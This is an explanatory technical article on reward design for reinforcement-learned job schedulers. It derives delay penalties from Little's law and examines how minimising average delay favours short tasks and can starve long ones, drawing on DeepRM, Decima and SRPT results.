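# Reward design for learned schedulers and planners that minimise delay

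## What does a learned scheduler do, and how does delay become its reward?

A scheduler decides which piece of waiting work goes next to a limited resource, such as a processor, a road junction, an elevator or a delivery van. Work keeps arriving, and whatever the scheduler passes over has to wait. Engineers traditionally hand-write a decision rule, such as "first come, first served" or "shortest job first". A learned scheduler gets its rule from reinforcement learning. A program called the agent makes many decisions, usually in simulation, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the decisions that bring the largest total. That number is the reward (a cost is a negative reward), and reward design means choosing it.

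Designers usually base a scheduler's reward on some measure of delay, such as the average time that tasks take to finish. A task, or job, here means any unit of work that arrives, waits, receives service and finishes. Training improves the chosen measure but may worsen anything the measure leaves out. A schedule with a low average can still keep a few tasks waiting for hours, put most of the delay on one group of users, or use more energy than it needs.

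### Where learned schedulers work

Much of the research concerns computing clusters, groups of machines that share one stream of jobs. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presented DeepRM, a scheduler for a simulated cluster in which every job needs a known amount of processor and memory for a known time. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) presented its successor, Decima, which handles jobs made of many dependent stages on Spark, a widely used data-processing system. Decima is trained to pick the next stage to run and the number of machine slots that the job may occupy. Some newer work leaves less of the scheduling to a learned agent. *Learning to Score* (2026) keeps the existing cluster scheduler and uses reinforcement learning only to tune the weights in its scoring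 functions, partly because a fully learned agent raises safety questions in production.

At a traffic signal, the tasks are vehicles and the scarce resource is green time. An agent described in *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) cut total travel time to 63% of that under a fixed timing plan. In the mid-1990s, Crites and Barto trained agents to run four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, as described in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*. Training took 60,000 hours of simulated elevator time and four days on a workstation.

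Delivery and routing add travel between tasks. Tian and Shone (2025), in *Stochastic dynamic job scheduling with interruptible setup and processing times*, model a single server that moves around a network to reach waiting jobs. The server could be a van visiting customers or a machine changing over between products. They use hand-built rules instead of learning, but the objective they minimise has the same form as in learned schedulers. The newest case is serving language models, where operators must decide which server takes each request and which requests run together. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency-Minimizing and Load-Balanced Request Scheduling for Edge LLM Inference*, train a scheduler that assigns requests to servers near users.

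### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the description of the system that the agent receives before it decides. It can be very small. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019) uses only the number of vehicles on each lane and the current phase of the lights. The state can also be incomplete. DeepRM's agent gets full details of the first ten waiting jobs but only a count of the others.

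An *action* is a choice the scheduler makes, such as starting a particular job, changing the lights or stopping at the next floor. The *policy* is the rule that turns each state into probabilities of actions. In DeepRM and Decima it is a neural network, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers, of which Decima has only 12,736. An *episode* is one training run in simulation, from a start state to a stopping point. DeepRM's episodes stop when every job in a fixed set has finished.

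Decima's training algorithm reflects the designer's goal only through the rewards. For each action in an episode, it adds up every reward that came after the action and subtracts a baseline, the average of the same total over several runs with identical job arrivals. It then makes the action more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. Using identical arrivals keeps luck out of the comparison, since a burst of large jobs brings heavy penalties whatever the scheduler did before it.

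*Discounting* means giving later rewards less weight. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The derivation below assumes γ = 1, which means no discounting.

### Measuring delay

Suppose three tasks, which need 1, 2 and 9 minutes, arrive together at a machine that runs one at a time. A task's *waiting time* runs from its arrival to the start of its service. Its *completion time*, called response time in queueing papers, runs from arrival to finish. *Slowdown* is completion time divided by the time the task would take if it ran alone, so the best value is 1. The *makespan* is the time when the last task in the batch finishes. A deadline measure counts the tasks that finish too late. A percentile is the value that a given share of tasks do not exceed. Operators often quote the 99th percentile to describe the *tail*, which is the longest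 delays.

| Measure (minutes, except slowdown and counts) | Order 1, 2, 9 | Order 9, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time of the 1-, 2- and 9-minute task | 0, 1, 3 | 11, 9, 0 |
| Average waiting time | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Completion time of the 1-, 2- and 9-minute task | 1, 3, 12 | 12, 11, 9 |
| Average completion time | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| Slowdown of the 1-, 2- and 9-minute task | 1, 1.5, 1.33 | 12, 5.5, 1 |
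| Average slowdown | 1.28 | 6.17 |
| Makespan | 12 | 12 |
| Tasks finishing after minute 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 99th percentile of completion time | 12 | 12 |

Serving the short tasks first halves the average completion time and cuts the average slowdown almost fivefold. Queueing theory generalises this order as shortest remaining processing time (SRPT), the rule that always serves the task with the least work left. The makespan stays the same, and so does the 99th percentile, which for three tasks is the slowest one. The number of missed deadlines depends on which tasks have deadlines. If all three are due by minute 10, short-first misses fewer. If only the 9-minute task is due by then, short-first misses its deadline and long-first meets it. Which schedule is better therefore depends on how delay is measured.

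Each field has its own versions of these measures. Crites and Barto list four for elevators: average waiting time, average time including the ride, the share of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds, and the sum of squared waiting times, which they chose. For language models, *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) uses time to first token (the wait before the first fragment of text appears) and average time per token, and reports the second as both an average and a 90th percentile.

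### From completion time to a penalty at every step

Giving the agent the average completion time as a reward at the end of each episode is not much use for lowering that average, because it is hard to tell from a single number which of many decisions were good. *Back to Basics* (2021) makes this point about traffic signals, where average travel time is available only once the simulation has ended. Scheduling language-model requests raises a milder form of the same problem. Li and colleagues point out that the latency an assignment causes is known only when the request finishes, several time slots later, after the scheduler has made many further assignments. They add a network that predicts the eventual outcome and spreads the credit back over the earlier decisions.

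The more common solution charges for delay while it accumulates. After its k-th action, at time tₖ, Decima's agent receives

rₖ = −(tₖ − tₖ₋₁) × Jₖ

where Jₖ is the number of jobs in the system since the previous action. The penalty is elapsed time multiplied by the number of tasks present.

When the tasks run in the order 1, 2, 9, three are present for the first minute (penalty 3), two for the next two minutes (penalty 4) and one for the last nine (penalty 9). The total penalty is 16, which equals the sum of the three completion times, 1 + 3 + 12. In the order 9, 2, 1, the penalties are 27, 4 and 1, which add up to 32, as do the completion times, 9 + 11 + 12. The totals match because each task adds one unit of penalty per minute from its arrival until it finishes, so the penalty it adds equals its completion time.

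Decima's reward must include the time elapsed between actions because Decima acts at irregular moments, whenever a job arrives or a stage ends. Without it, the agent would be penalised per decision regardless of how much time had passed, and a schedule with fewer decisions would appear to cause less delay than it does. DeepRM doesn't need this factor because it works in steps of fixed length. To minimise average completion time, it sets the reward at each step to minus the number of unfinished jobs.

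### Little's law

The step from a total to a long-run average rests on Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory. It states that L = λW, where L is the average number of tasks in the system, λ is the average rate at which they arrive and W is the average time each one spends there. John Little published a proof in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a three-line version. It considers a period of length T that begins and ends with the system empty. If N tasks arrive in that period, and A is the area under the graph of the number of tasks present against time, then L = A/T, λ = N/T and W = A/N, and multiplying the last two gives the first. A appears in both L and W because, as Little explains, a customer counted in the line is also accumulating minutes of waiting.

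For the three tasks in short-first order, A is 16 and T is 12, so L is 1.33. With λ at 3/12, W is 5.33 minutes, as in the table.

Decima's training minimises the time average of the penalties, which is L. The scheduler doesn't affect how fast jobs arrive, so λ is fixed and any reduction in L reduces W in proportion. A scheduler that can refuse tasks could lower L just by accepting fewer of them, without finishing the remaining tasks any sooner.

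Little's law needs no assumption about the pattern of arrivals or the order of service, but it must be applied carefully when the measurement period ends with work unfinished. Little's extended version, which *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) restates for comparing scheduling rules, counts tasks already present at the start as arrivals. W, the average time per task, then includes only time spent inside the period, so it understates the delay of tasks still waiting at the end. An agent that can predict when a training episode will end therefore has reason to push large jobs past that point, so Decima's training stops episodes at random times.

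When work keeps arriving indefinitely, the sum of penalties grows without limit, so only an average makes sense as an objective. Decima therefore subtracts a moving average of past rewards from each reward, so that it maximises the long-run average instead of the sum. Tian and Shone and *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (2026) also minimise long-run average cost. The average is finite only if the system can keep up with arrivals. Its *load*, the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the system can do it, has to stay below 1, and the policy must not waste the spare capacity.

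In traffic control, Zheng and colleagues reach the same result with a slightly different count. They penalise queue length, which counts stationary vehicles but not those still driving up to the junction. They show that average travel time equals τq̄/N + l/μ, where τ is the length of the period, q̄ the average total queue, N the number of vehicles, l the length of the road and μ the free-flow speed. The last term is constant, so minimising the average queue minimises average travel time. Likewise, for the three tasks in either order, total completion time exceeds total waiting time by the 12 minutes of work. The equivalence fails when the schedule changes the amount of work. On Spark, spreading a job over too many machine slots increases its total processing time, which a penalty on waiting jobs alone would not count.

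### Variants of the penalty

Other measures need only a different penalty per task. For average slowdown, DeepRM's reward at each time step is minus the sum of 1/Tⱼ over all jobs j in the system, where Tⱼ is the job's own duration. A job that stays for Cⱼ steps adds Cⱼ/Tⱼ, its slowdown, to the total penalty. In the example, the 1-minute task adds a penalty of 1 per minute and the 9-minute task adds 1/9 per minute. The total for the short-first order is 3.83, three times the average in the table. Mao and colleagues prefer this measure for DeepRM because they think average completion time can bias the solution towards large jobs.

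When the goal is to minimise makespan, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every time step in which any job is unfinished. Both orders of the three tasks give a total penalty of 12, so the agent has no reason to choose one over the other.

These are all examples of a holding cost, a term from queueing theory. Tian and Shone give each job of type i a holding cost of cᵢ per unit of time in the system, then sum cᵢxᵢ over the types, where xᵢ is the number of type i jobs present. Setting every cᵢ to 1 gives completion time, and setting each cᵢ to one over the job's duration gives slowdown. A designer can also set cᵢ according to how urgent type i is.

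Deadlines and percentiles fit this pattern less well. A deadline calls for a lump sum at a particular moment. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) rewards each unit of service by its value minus the cost of electricity, adds a bonus for completion, and subtracts penalties for work unfinished at the deadline and for service given to jobs that then fail. A percentile describes a whole set of tasks and can't be divided into a share for each task. Mao and colleagues suggest that Decima could take its reward from the 90th percentile of observed job durations, but they report no trial of this.

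A measure that works well in a report can also fail as a reward. *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026) trains a policy to group language-model requests into batches that a graphics processor handles together. The time between tokens is a standard measure of user experience, but a batch of one request minimises it trivially, leaving the processor mostly idle while the queue grows. The measure excludes requests that have not started, whereas Decima's penalty counts every job present, running or not. The paper instead uses throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, as the reward.

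### What the derivation discards

Adding up task-minutes of delay loses track of which tasks were delayed. Ten tasks delayed by six minutes each add up to 60 task-minutes, and so does one task delayed by an hour while the other nine run without delay. The total is the same whether the task delayed by an hour is short or long, and whether or not its user has already had other delays that day.

The penalty for a minute of waiting is also the same whether it is a task's first or its sixty-first. *Starvation*, in which a task waits without bound or far longer than is acceptable because others keep going first, therefore doesn't raise the penalty per minute. A starved task adds one unit per minute, the same as a task that has just arrived, so if serving it would hold up two others for as long as it runs, making it wait longer gives a lower total penalty.

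Little's law holds for each class of tasks separately, and the overall average completion time weights each class by its share of arrivals, so a large delay to a small class can have little effect on the average. If a class makes up 1% of arrivals and its average completion time rises by 50 minutes, the overall average rises by only half a minute. If the other 99% of tasks finish just over half a minute sooner, the overall average falls, and a scheduler trained to minimise that average is rewarded for the trade.

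Electricity use, spending, equipment wear and other factors affect a delay-based reward only if they slow something down. Li and colleagues give an example from language-model serving. A scheduler that minimises only latency may keep sending requests to the most capable server and push it towards its memory limit, where one burst of long requests can delay everything on it. The reward doesn't reflect this growing risk until the delay occurs.

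### How discounting shrinks late delay

When γ is below 1, the penalties no longer add up to total completion time. The DeepRM paper states that its reward matches total slowdown at γ = 1. Zheng and colleagues also set γ to 1 in their proof, although they define their agent's return with a discount factor. If γ is 0.99 per minute, a minute of delay 100 minutes from now counts as 0.37 of a minute, and one 500 minutes from now counts as less than 0.01.

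With a discount factor of γ per minute, the penalty for a task that will stay in the system for another C minutes is (1 − γᶜ)/(1 − γ) instead of C. This penalty levels off as C grows. At γ = 0.99 it never exceeds 100, so leaving a task unserved forever adds no more penalty than 100 minutes of undiscounted delay.

The levelling-off favours schedules that concentrate delay in a few tasks. For example, suppose an uneven plan finishes two tasks after 1 and 21 minutes, and an even plan finishes them after 10 and 11. Without discounting, the even plan has the lower total, 21 against 22. At γ = 0.99 both plans total 20.03, and at γ = 0.9 the uneven plan has the lower total, 9.9 against 13.4.

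Discounting does not always change the choice. In the batch of 1, 2 and 9 minutes, the short-first order never has more tasks present than the long-first order, so it is better for every γ. The choice can change when a decision has an immediate drawback but reduces delay later. *The Value of Temporary Control for the M/M/1 Queue* (2026) studies a single queue whose operator can pay to change the service rate for an initial period, and finds that discounting affects the later savings in holding cost more than the initial payment. In the two-queue model of *A Simple Policy for Multiple Queues with Size-Independent Service Times* (2013), the server visits one queue once and then the other k times in each cycle. The best k rises as γ falls, so with heavier discounting the less-visited queue waits longer between visits. The batching agent in *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* uses discounting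 to favour near-term throughput.

When decisions come at irregular times, a fixed discount per decision would shrink the same minute of delay by different amounts, so queueing models often discount by elapsed time. *On the Control of Fork-Join Networks* (2015) multiplies the holding cost at time t by e^(−δt), where δ is the decay rate, and Crites and Barto do the same for elevators with a rate of 0.01. If that rate is per second, like the simulator's other timings, a penalty one minute ahead gets 55% of its full weight and one five minutes ahead gets 5%. A long-run average cost has no such decay, so a task that never gets served permanently adds one to the average number in the system.

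## Why does minimising average delay put short tasks first, and when do long tasks starve?

Penalising a scheduler at every moment for each unfinished task rewards it for clearing tasks quickly, and an hour of machine time clears more short tasks than long ones. On a single machine, serving the shortest task first gives the lowest possible average delay. Under this rule, a long task still finishes if shorter tasks leave the machine some spare time, but otherwise it may wait forever.

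### The exchange argument

Suppose two waiting tasks need a and b minutes, where a is less than b, and a schedule runs them back to back from time s, with the longer one first. They finish at s + b and s + b + a. After a swap, they finish at s + a and s + a + b. The first finish comes b − a minutes earlier and the second is unchanged. Other tasks are unaffected because the pair occupies the machine for the same period. The swap therefore always lowers the sum of completion times by b − a. Changing the order 9, 2, 1 to 1, 2, 9 takes three such swaps, which save 7, 8 and 1 minutes and lower the sum from 32 to 16.

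When tasks arrive over time, the same argument applies to the work each task has left. Suppose the machine is serving one task while another with less work left is waiting. Take all the machine time the schedule will give these two from now on, and give it to the shorter one until it finishes, then to the longer one. The later of the two finish times stays the same, and the earlier one comes sooner because the machine no longer spends any time on the longer task first. The number of tasks present is therefore never higher than before, and for a while it is lower. Repeating this step until no such pair is left produces SRPT.

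SRPT thus minimises the number of tasks present at each moment as well as on average, so it is also the best rule under any discount factor. Schrage published the optimality proof in 1968, two years after he and Miller derived SRPT's average completion time, according to Grosof, Scully and Harchol-Balter (2018), *SRPT for Multiserver Systems*. SRPT achieves the lowest possible average completion time on every sequence of arrivals (Harchol-Balter, 2013, *Scheduling*), so the result needs no assumption about randomness. It does require a single machine, known task lengths and interruptions that add no overhead.

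How much delay short-first scheduling saves depends on how much task sizes vary and how busy the system is. Under first come, first served, many small tasks can get stuck behind one very large one, and *How to Schedule Near-Optimally under Real-World Constraints* (2021) notes that part of the average delay grows in direct proportion to the variability of task sizes. SRPT's average delay is much less sensitive to this variability. As load ρ approaches 1, the average delay under first come, first served grows like 1/(1 − ρ). Lin, Wierman and Zwart proved in *The Average Response Time in a Heavy-traffic SRPT Queue* that SRPT's average grows more slowly than this whenever task sizes have no upper limit. When very large tasks are common enough, it grows only like the logarithm of 1/(1 − ρ). A learned scheduler therefore has the strongest incentive to put short tasks first when the system is busy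 and task sizes are very uneven.

### One long task in a stream of short ones

Suppose a machine has a 10-minute task waiting at time 0. One-minute tasks arrive every 1.25 minutes, starting at time 0, so the short tasks alone create a load of 0.8.

If short tasks always go first, each one finishes a minute after it arrives. The long task gets the remaining quarter of a minute in each 1.25-minute cycle, so it needs 40 cycles and finishes at minute 50. By then 40 short tasks have also finished. The completion times sum to 50 + 40 × 1 = 90 minutes, an average of about 2.2 minutes over the 41 tasks.

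If the long task goes first, it finishes at minute 10, when eight short tasks are waiting. The first of them takes 11 minutes from arrival to finish, the next 10.75, and so on down to 1.25 for the fortieth, which clears the backlog at minute 50. The short tasks add up to 245 task-minutes and the long one adds 10, so the total is 255 and the average is about 6.2 minutes per task.

The machine does the same 50 minutes of work either way. Making the long task wait an extra 40 minutes saves the short ones 205 task-minutes between them, so a scheduler trained on the average has good reason to do it. (A penalty on squared completion times would reverse the ranking.)

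The first schedule prioritises tasks by original length, but SRPT uses remaining length, a difference that Harchol-Balter stresses. Under SRPT, new arrivals no longer interrupt the long task once it has less than a minute left. The long task then finishes at minute 46 or 47, depending on how the scheduler breaks a tie, and the sum falls slightly to 88.5.

The 10-minute task takes longer to finish when short tasks arrive more often. If the short tasks use a fraction r of the machine, the long task gets the remaining 1 − r and finishes after about 10/(1 − r) minutes. That is 100 minutes when r is 0.9 and 1,000 minutes when r is 0.99. If a one-minute task arrives every minute, r is 1 and the long task never finishes.

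The delay penalty still favours this outcome. With short tasks first, two tasks are present at all times, the long one and the short one in service, so the penalty is 2 per minute. Serving the long task would remove it but leave ten extra short tasks waiting. With no spare capacity, that backlog would never clear, so eleven tasks would be present from then on. An agent that starves the long task therefore maximises its reward. Its reported results may also look excellent, because the average completion time covers only finished tasks and is exactly one minute without the long task.

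### Expected completion time by task size

Real arrivals are irregular, and long tasks keep arriving too. The standard model has one machine, tasks that arrive independently of each other at an average rate λ (a Poisson process), and sizes drawn at random from a fixed distribution. For a task of size x under SRPT, the formula in Lin and colleagues can be written as

E[T(x)] = ∫₀ˣ dt / (1 − ρ(t)) + A(x) / (2(1 − ρ(x))²)

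where A(x) = λ(∫₀ˣ t² dF(t) + x²(1 − F(x))).

Here F(x) is the share of tasks no larger than x, and ρ(x) = λ∫₀ˣ t dF(t) is the load that those tasks bring.

The first term is the time from the start of service to the finish. When the task has t minutes of work left, only new arrivals smaller than t can interrupt it. They take up a fraction ρ(t) of the machine's time, so each minute of progress takes 1/(1 − ρ(t)) minutes on average. Interruptions become rarer as the task nears its end.

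The second term is the wait before service starts. A(x) reflects the work ahead of an arriving task. This work comes from tasks smaller than x and from larger tasks that the machine has already worked down to x or less. Sizes are squared because a task twice as large occupies the machine for twice as long and has, on average, twice as much work left when a new task arrives during that time. One factor of 1 − ρ(x) in the denominator accounts for the queue that these tasks form among themselves, and the other accounts for smaller tasks that arrive during the wait and are served first.

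The usual benchmark for fairness is equal sharing, which queueing theorists call processor sharing: the machine divides its speed equally among all the tasks present. The expected completion time is then

E[T(x)] = x / (1 − ρ)

so every size has the same slowdown, 1/(1 − ρ), which is 5 at a load of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. By this formula a 10-minute task at load 0.8 takes 50 minutes on average, exactly what the long task took in the example with short tasks first. A 1-minute task would take 5 minutes instead of 1. Measured against equal sharing, the long task in the example lost nothing.

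### When every size gains

The only load in the SRPT formula is ρ(x), the load from tasks of size x or smaller, whereas under equal sharing the total load slows every task. A task therefore progresses faster under SRPT once it has started, but this may not make up for the wait beforehand.

The two formulas settle it for low loads. The time saved after the start is the integral from 0 to x of 1/(1 − ρ) − 1/(1 − ρ(t)), and this is at least A(x)/(1 − ρ). The wait is A(x)/(2(1 − ρ(x))²). SRPT is therefore at least as good for size x whenever

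2(1 − ρ(x))² ≥ 1 − ρ.

Since ρ(x) can't exceed ρ, the condition holds for every size when ρ is at most one half. This is the All-Can-Win theorem, which Harchol-Balter proves in a chapter on SRPT's fairness. It holds for any distribution of sizes, but only on a single machine with Poisson arrivals and no overhead for interruptions. It compares averages for each size, so an individual task may still finish later than it would have under equal sharing. The theorem also compares SRPT only with equal sharing. Under first come, first served, the 10-minute task in the example would have finished at minute 10 because it arrived first.

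The same condition still protects most tasks at higher loads. At every load below 1, it holds for any size x where tasks of size x or smaller make up no more than about 85% of the work. Only tasks above that threshold, at the very top of the size range, can do worse on average.

That number depends on the distribution of task sizes. In *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001) concentrated on heavy-tailed sizes, where a few giant tasks hold much of the total work, and found the unfairness "surprisingly small". The 85% condition helps explain why. If the largest 1% of tasks account for half the work, the other 99% are well below the threshold and gain at any load below 1.

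Long tasks do worse when task sizes vary less. The table gives average slowdowns from the two formulas at a load of 0.9 for exponentially distributed sizes. Under this common textbook assumption, large tasks are rare and extremely large ones are almost absent.

| Task size, as a multiple of the average | Share of tasks that are larger | Slowdown under SRPT | Slowdown under equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
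| 1 | 37% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 5.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 8.7 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 12.6 | 10 |
| 7.5 | 0.06% | 16.1 | 10 |

About 1.3% of tasks do worse under SRPT than under equal sharing. Their slowdown peaks at about 16, then falls slowly back towards 10 for larger tasks, which spend so long in service that the initial wait hardly matters. Gong and Williamson (2005), in *Revisiting Unfairness in Web Server Scheduling*, call the range of sizes that do worse the "crossover region", and cite earlier theory showing that SRPT is no worse than equal sharing for the very largest tasks.

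### Do long tasks starve below full load?

In the standard model, SRPT eventually finishes every task if the load is below full, despite the usual objection that a steady stream of small tasks can keep a large one waiting indefinitely. *The Case for SRPT Scheduling in Web Servers* (Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park, 1998) makes this point for systems in steady state, and so measures starvation by slowdown instead. At a load of 0.9, it reports average slowdowns as high as 10 or 11 for exponential sizes, in line with the table at about the 99th percentile of size, and none above 1.6 for a heavy-tailed distribution with the same mean.

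They explain the contrast by how much of the arriving work can interrupt the largest tasks. In the heavy-tailed case, the largest 1% of tasks account for more than half of all work, so less than half of the arriving work can interrupt them. With exponential sizes, the largest 1% account for only 5% of the work, and the other 95% can interrupt them. The figure of 1.6 can't hold for the very largest tasks, though. By the formula, a task at the upper limit of their heavy-tailed distribution takes more than nine times its own length, because nearly all other work has priority over it. Such tasks are extremely rare, and equal sharing would slow them by a factor of 10.

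Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues report a similar result from a trial on a working web server in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*. They modified Linux and the Apache web server to send small files first, then replayed about a million requests from the 1998 football World Cup site. Even at a load of 0.95, only 500 requests finished later than under standard fair sharing. But they used a softened form of SRPT with six priority classes. They put roughly the largest 0.5% to 1% of requests together in the lowest class, where they shared the connection equally, and considered this necessary to keep the largest from starving.

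Some tasks fare much worse under SRPT when sizes are spread evenly. In *Fair Efficiency, or Low Average Delay without Starvation*, Gorinsky and Jechlitschek simulated 3,000 messages sharing a network link at 95% load, with sizes spread uniformly between a minimum and a maximum a thousand times larger. About 5% of messages finished later under SRPT than under equal sharing, and the worst-affected message in one run took about 50 times as long. By the formula, the average time for the largest size is only about six times its equal-sharing value. Averages for each size, including those in the All-Can-Win theorem, can therefore hide much longer delays for particular tasks, which matter for the tail of the delay distribution.

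Some of the disagreement over SRPT comes from the word "starvation". Gorinsky and Jechlitschek apply it to any message that finishes later than it would under equal sharing, even by a second. Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park use it to mean a high average slowdown. Both definitions cover tasks that do eventually get served, whereas a literally starved task never does. The distinction may not matter much to a user whose job takes 16 times its own length when an average job takes 1.5 times.

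The assumption of random arrivals also matters. Bender, Chakrabarti and Muthukrishnan proved in 1998 that SRPT can give large files an arbitrarily high slowdown, as Harchol-Balter and colleagues acknowledge in the web-server paper. Their proof lets an adversary choose the arrivals. The adversary can simply send short tasks back to back for as long as it likes, as in the example at load 1. Poisson arrivals at a moderate load make such a long run very unlikely, but a daily rush hour or an automated client that submits thousands of small jobs could produce one.

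### What happens in overload

A long task's average completion time depends on ρ(x), the load from tasks no larger than itself. As ρ(x) approaches 1, both terms of the formula grow without limit. If the total load is above 1, there is a size at which ρ(x) reaches 1. Tasks below that size still finish in a finite average time, as if the larger ones did not exist. Tasks above it get almost no service while the overload lasts, and they starve if it is permanent. Bansal and Harchol-Balter derived exact expressions for average completion time by size under overload, for both SRPT and equal sharing.

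With exponential sizes and work arriving 20% faster than the machine can do it, the cut-off is about 3.2 times the average size, so the largest 4% of tasks starve while the other 96% are still served. The backlog grows under any scheduling rule, because the machine can't do a sixth of the work that arrives. SRPT concentrates this excess in as few tasks as possible, which minimises the number that starve, and Gong and Williamson count this in its favour. Equal sharing spreads the excess over all tasks, so the number present keeps growing and new tasks take longer and longer to finish.

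Most overloads are temporary. Schroeder and Harchol-Balter (2002), in *Web servers under overload*, observe that work sometimes arrives faster than even well-managed web servers can complete it. When the World Cup requests came from distant machines over the internet, the server was overloaded at times even though its average load was 0.9, which is below capacity. These overloads hurt fair sharing far more than SRPT because many more unfinished requests built up under fair sharing. Under SRPT, large tasks wait until the overload has passed and the server has finished the smaller tasks left from it.

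For a scheduler trained to minimise average delay, the best policy therefore delays long tasks but finishes them when the system is below full load, and abandons them when it is above. The arrival rate that a designer chooses for the simulator can determine which policy the agent learns, even though the reward is the same.

### Several servers

Running short tasks first is not always best on a cluster with many machines. The extension of SRPT to k servers runs the k tasks with the least remaining work. This still minimises total completion time when all tasks are present at the start. It may not when tasks arrive later, because finishing the small tasks first can leave one large task running alone while the other servers sit idle. Grosof and colleagues recount a 1997 result that this policy's average delay can exceed the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor when arrivals are adversarial.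 They also proved that with random arrivals, and under mild conditions on task sizes, the ratio of its average delay to the optimum approaches 1 as load approaches 1.

That left open whether any policy could do better at ordinary loads. Grosof and Hurtado-Lange (2025) found one in *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads*. Their policy, SEK-SMOD, follows multiserver SRPT except in certain states with exactly k + 1 tasks, where k is the number of servers. In those states, it serves the largest task and leaves the second-largest waiting.

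Starting a long task early can reduce total delay. Suppose two servers have three tasks of 1, 1 and 2 minutes. SRPT runs both 1-minute tasks first, then the 2-minute task alone, so the tasks finish at minutes 1, 1 and 3. If the 2-minute task instead starts immediately alongside one of the short ones, the tasks finish at minutes 1, 2 and 2. Both sums are 5, but the second schedule has both servers free at minute 2. If two more 1-minute tasks arrive then, the five completion times, each measured from the task's arrival, total 7, against 8 under SRPT. If the two tasks arrive at minute 1 instead, they have to wait because the long task is occupying a server, and the total is 9, against 8 under SRPT.

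The policy's benefit therefore depends on when the next tasks arrive. If they arrive at a bad moment, SEK-SMOD switches to a second mode that never holds more total unfinished work than SRPT would have had. Grosof and Hurtado-Lange proved that, for Poisson arrivals, the gains outweigh the losses on average at every load below 1, for every task size distribution and any system with two or more servers. Near full load, the relative gain must be small wherever multiserver SRPT is already close to optimal.

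A learned scheduler on a cluster may thus have a reason to start a long task early, even if its reward includes only average delay, because doing so helps keep all the servers busy later. This gives long tasks little protection in a crowded system, where many more than k + 1 tasks are waiting and SEK-SMOD serves the shortest first, as SRPT does.

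## What have trained schedulers done to long tasks?

Serving short tasks first minimises average delay on one machine that can interrupt its work. A trained scheduler may not learn that rule, because it is trained in simulated episodes that end and usually can't interrupt a task that has started. In experiments, long tasks tend to fare worse. How much worse depends on the reward metric, the set-up of the training episodes, and the choices open to the agent.

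### Holding long tasks back on purpose

In the DeepRM experiments by Mao and colleagues, about 80% of jobs ran for 1 to 3 time steps and the rest for 10 to 15. Each job needed between a quarter and a half of either the processor or the memory and a little of the other, so only a handful could run at once. Once a job started, it ran until it finished.

"Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared DeepRM, a scheduler trained to minimise average slowdown, with three hand-written rules: shortest job first, a "packer" that picks the job that best fits the free resources, and a rule modelled on an existing scheduler called Tetris, which combines the other two. All three rules start a job whenever one fits, but DeepRM can wait. At a load of 110%, it held back a job that would have fit in 23.4% of time steps. More than 99% of the jobs it held back were long ones.

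Idling can lower average delay when a running task can't be interrupted. Suppose a machine is free, a 10-minute task has just arrived, and a 1-minute task will arrive in a minute. If the machine starts the long task at once, each task finishes 10 minutes after it arrived, for a total delay of 20 minutes. If the machine idles for a minute and runs the short task first, the short task finishes 1 minute after it arrived and the long one 12 minutes after, for a total of 13.

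DeepRM's agent gets no information about when the next short job will arrive, but four out of five arrivals are short, and training adapts its policy to the fact that one is likely to arrive soon. Compared with the Tetris-style rule, DeepRM gave short jobs a much lower slowdown and long jobs a higher one.

By the same reasoning, the agent could hold a long job back any number of times. The penalty per step for a waiting job stays constant, and DeepRM's state doesn't record how long each job has waited, so if holding the job back was worthwhile once, it is worthwhile again whenever the same situation recurs.

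### Slowdown or completion time

Mao and colleagues also trained a second version of DeepRM on average completion time and compared both versions at a load of 130%.

| Scheduler | Average slowdown | Average completion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM trained on slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM trained on completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris-style rule | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |
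| Packer | 12.46 | 27.98 |

Each version is the best scheduler on the metric it was trained on. But the version trained on slowdown does worse on completion time than two of the hand-written rules.

Switching the reward from completion time to slowdown, which penalises each step of delay less for longer jobs, cut average slowdown by about a third and raised average completion time by 16%. These two changes can occur together only if delay moves from shorter jobs to longer ones.

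Wang, Harwood and Rodriguez (2024), in *Deep Back-Filling*, report a similar trade-off with SchedInspector, an earlier system in which a trained agent accepts or rejects each job that a hand-written rule proposes. Its reward is bounded slowdown, a variant of slowdown that keeps very short jobs from dominating the average. Adding SchedInspector to a smallest-job-first rule lowered average slowdown from 73.3 to 62.2, but it made the average wait much longer because the agent rejected most proposals and left processor cores idle for long periods.

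Training on a different metric can also remove the preference for short tasks. When Mao and colleagues trained Decima to minimise the makespan of a batch, it no longer prioritised finishing any job early, and many jobs finished together near the end.

### Overload in short episodes

DeepRM's tests go up to a load of 190%, at which a cluster that kept receiving jobs would fall further and further behind. But jobs arrive for only 50 steps in each experiment, and a training episode ends only when every job in it has finished. At 130% load, those 50 steps bring 65 steps' worth of work, and the cluster can do the extra 15 steps' worth after arrivals stop, so every long job eventually runs.

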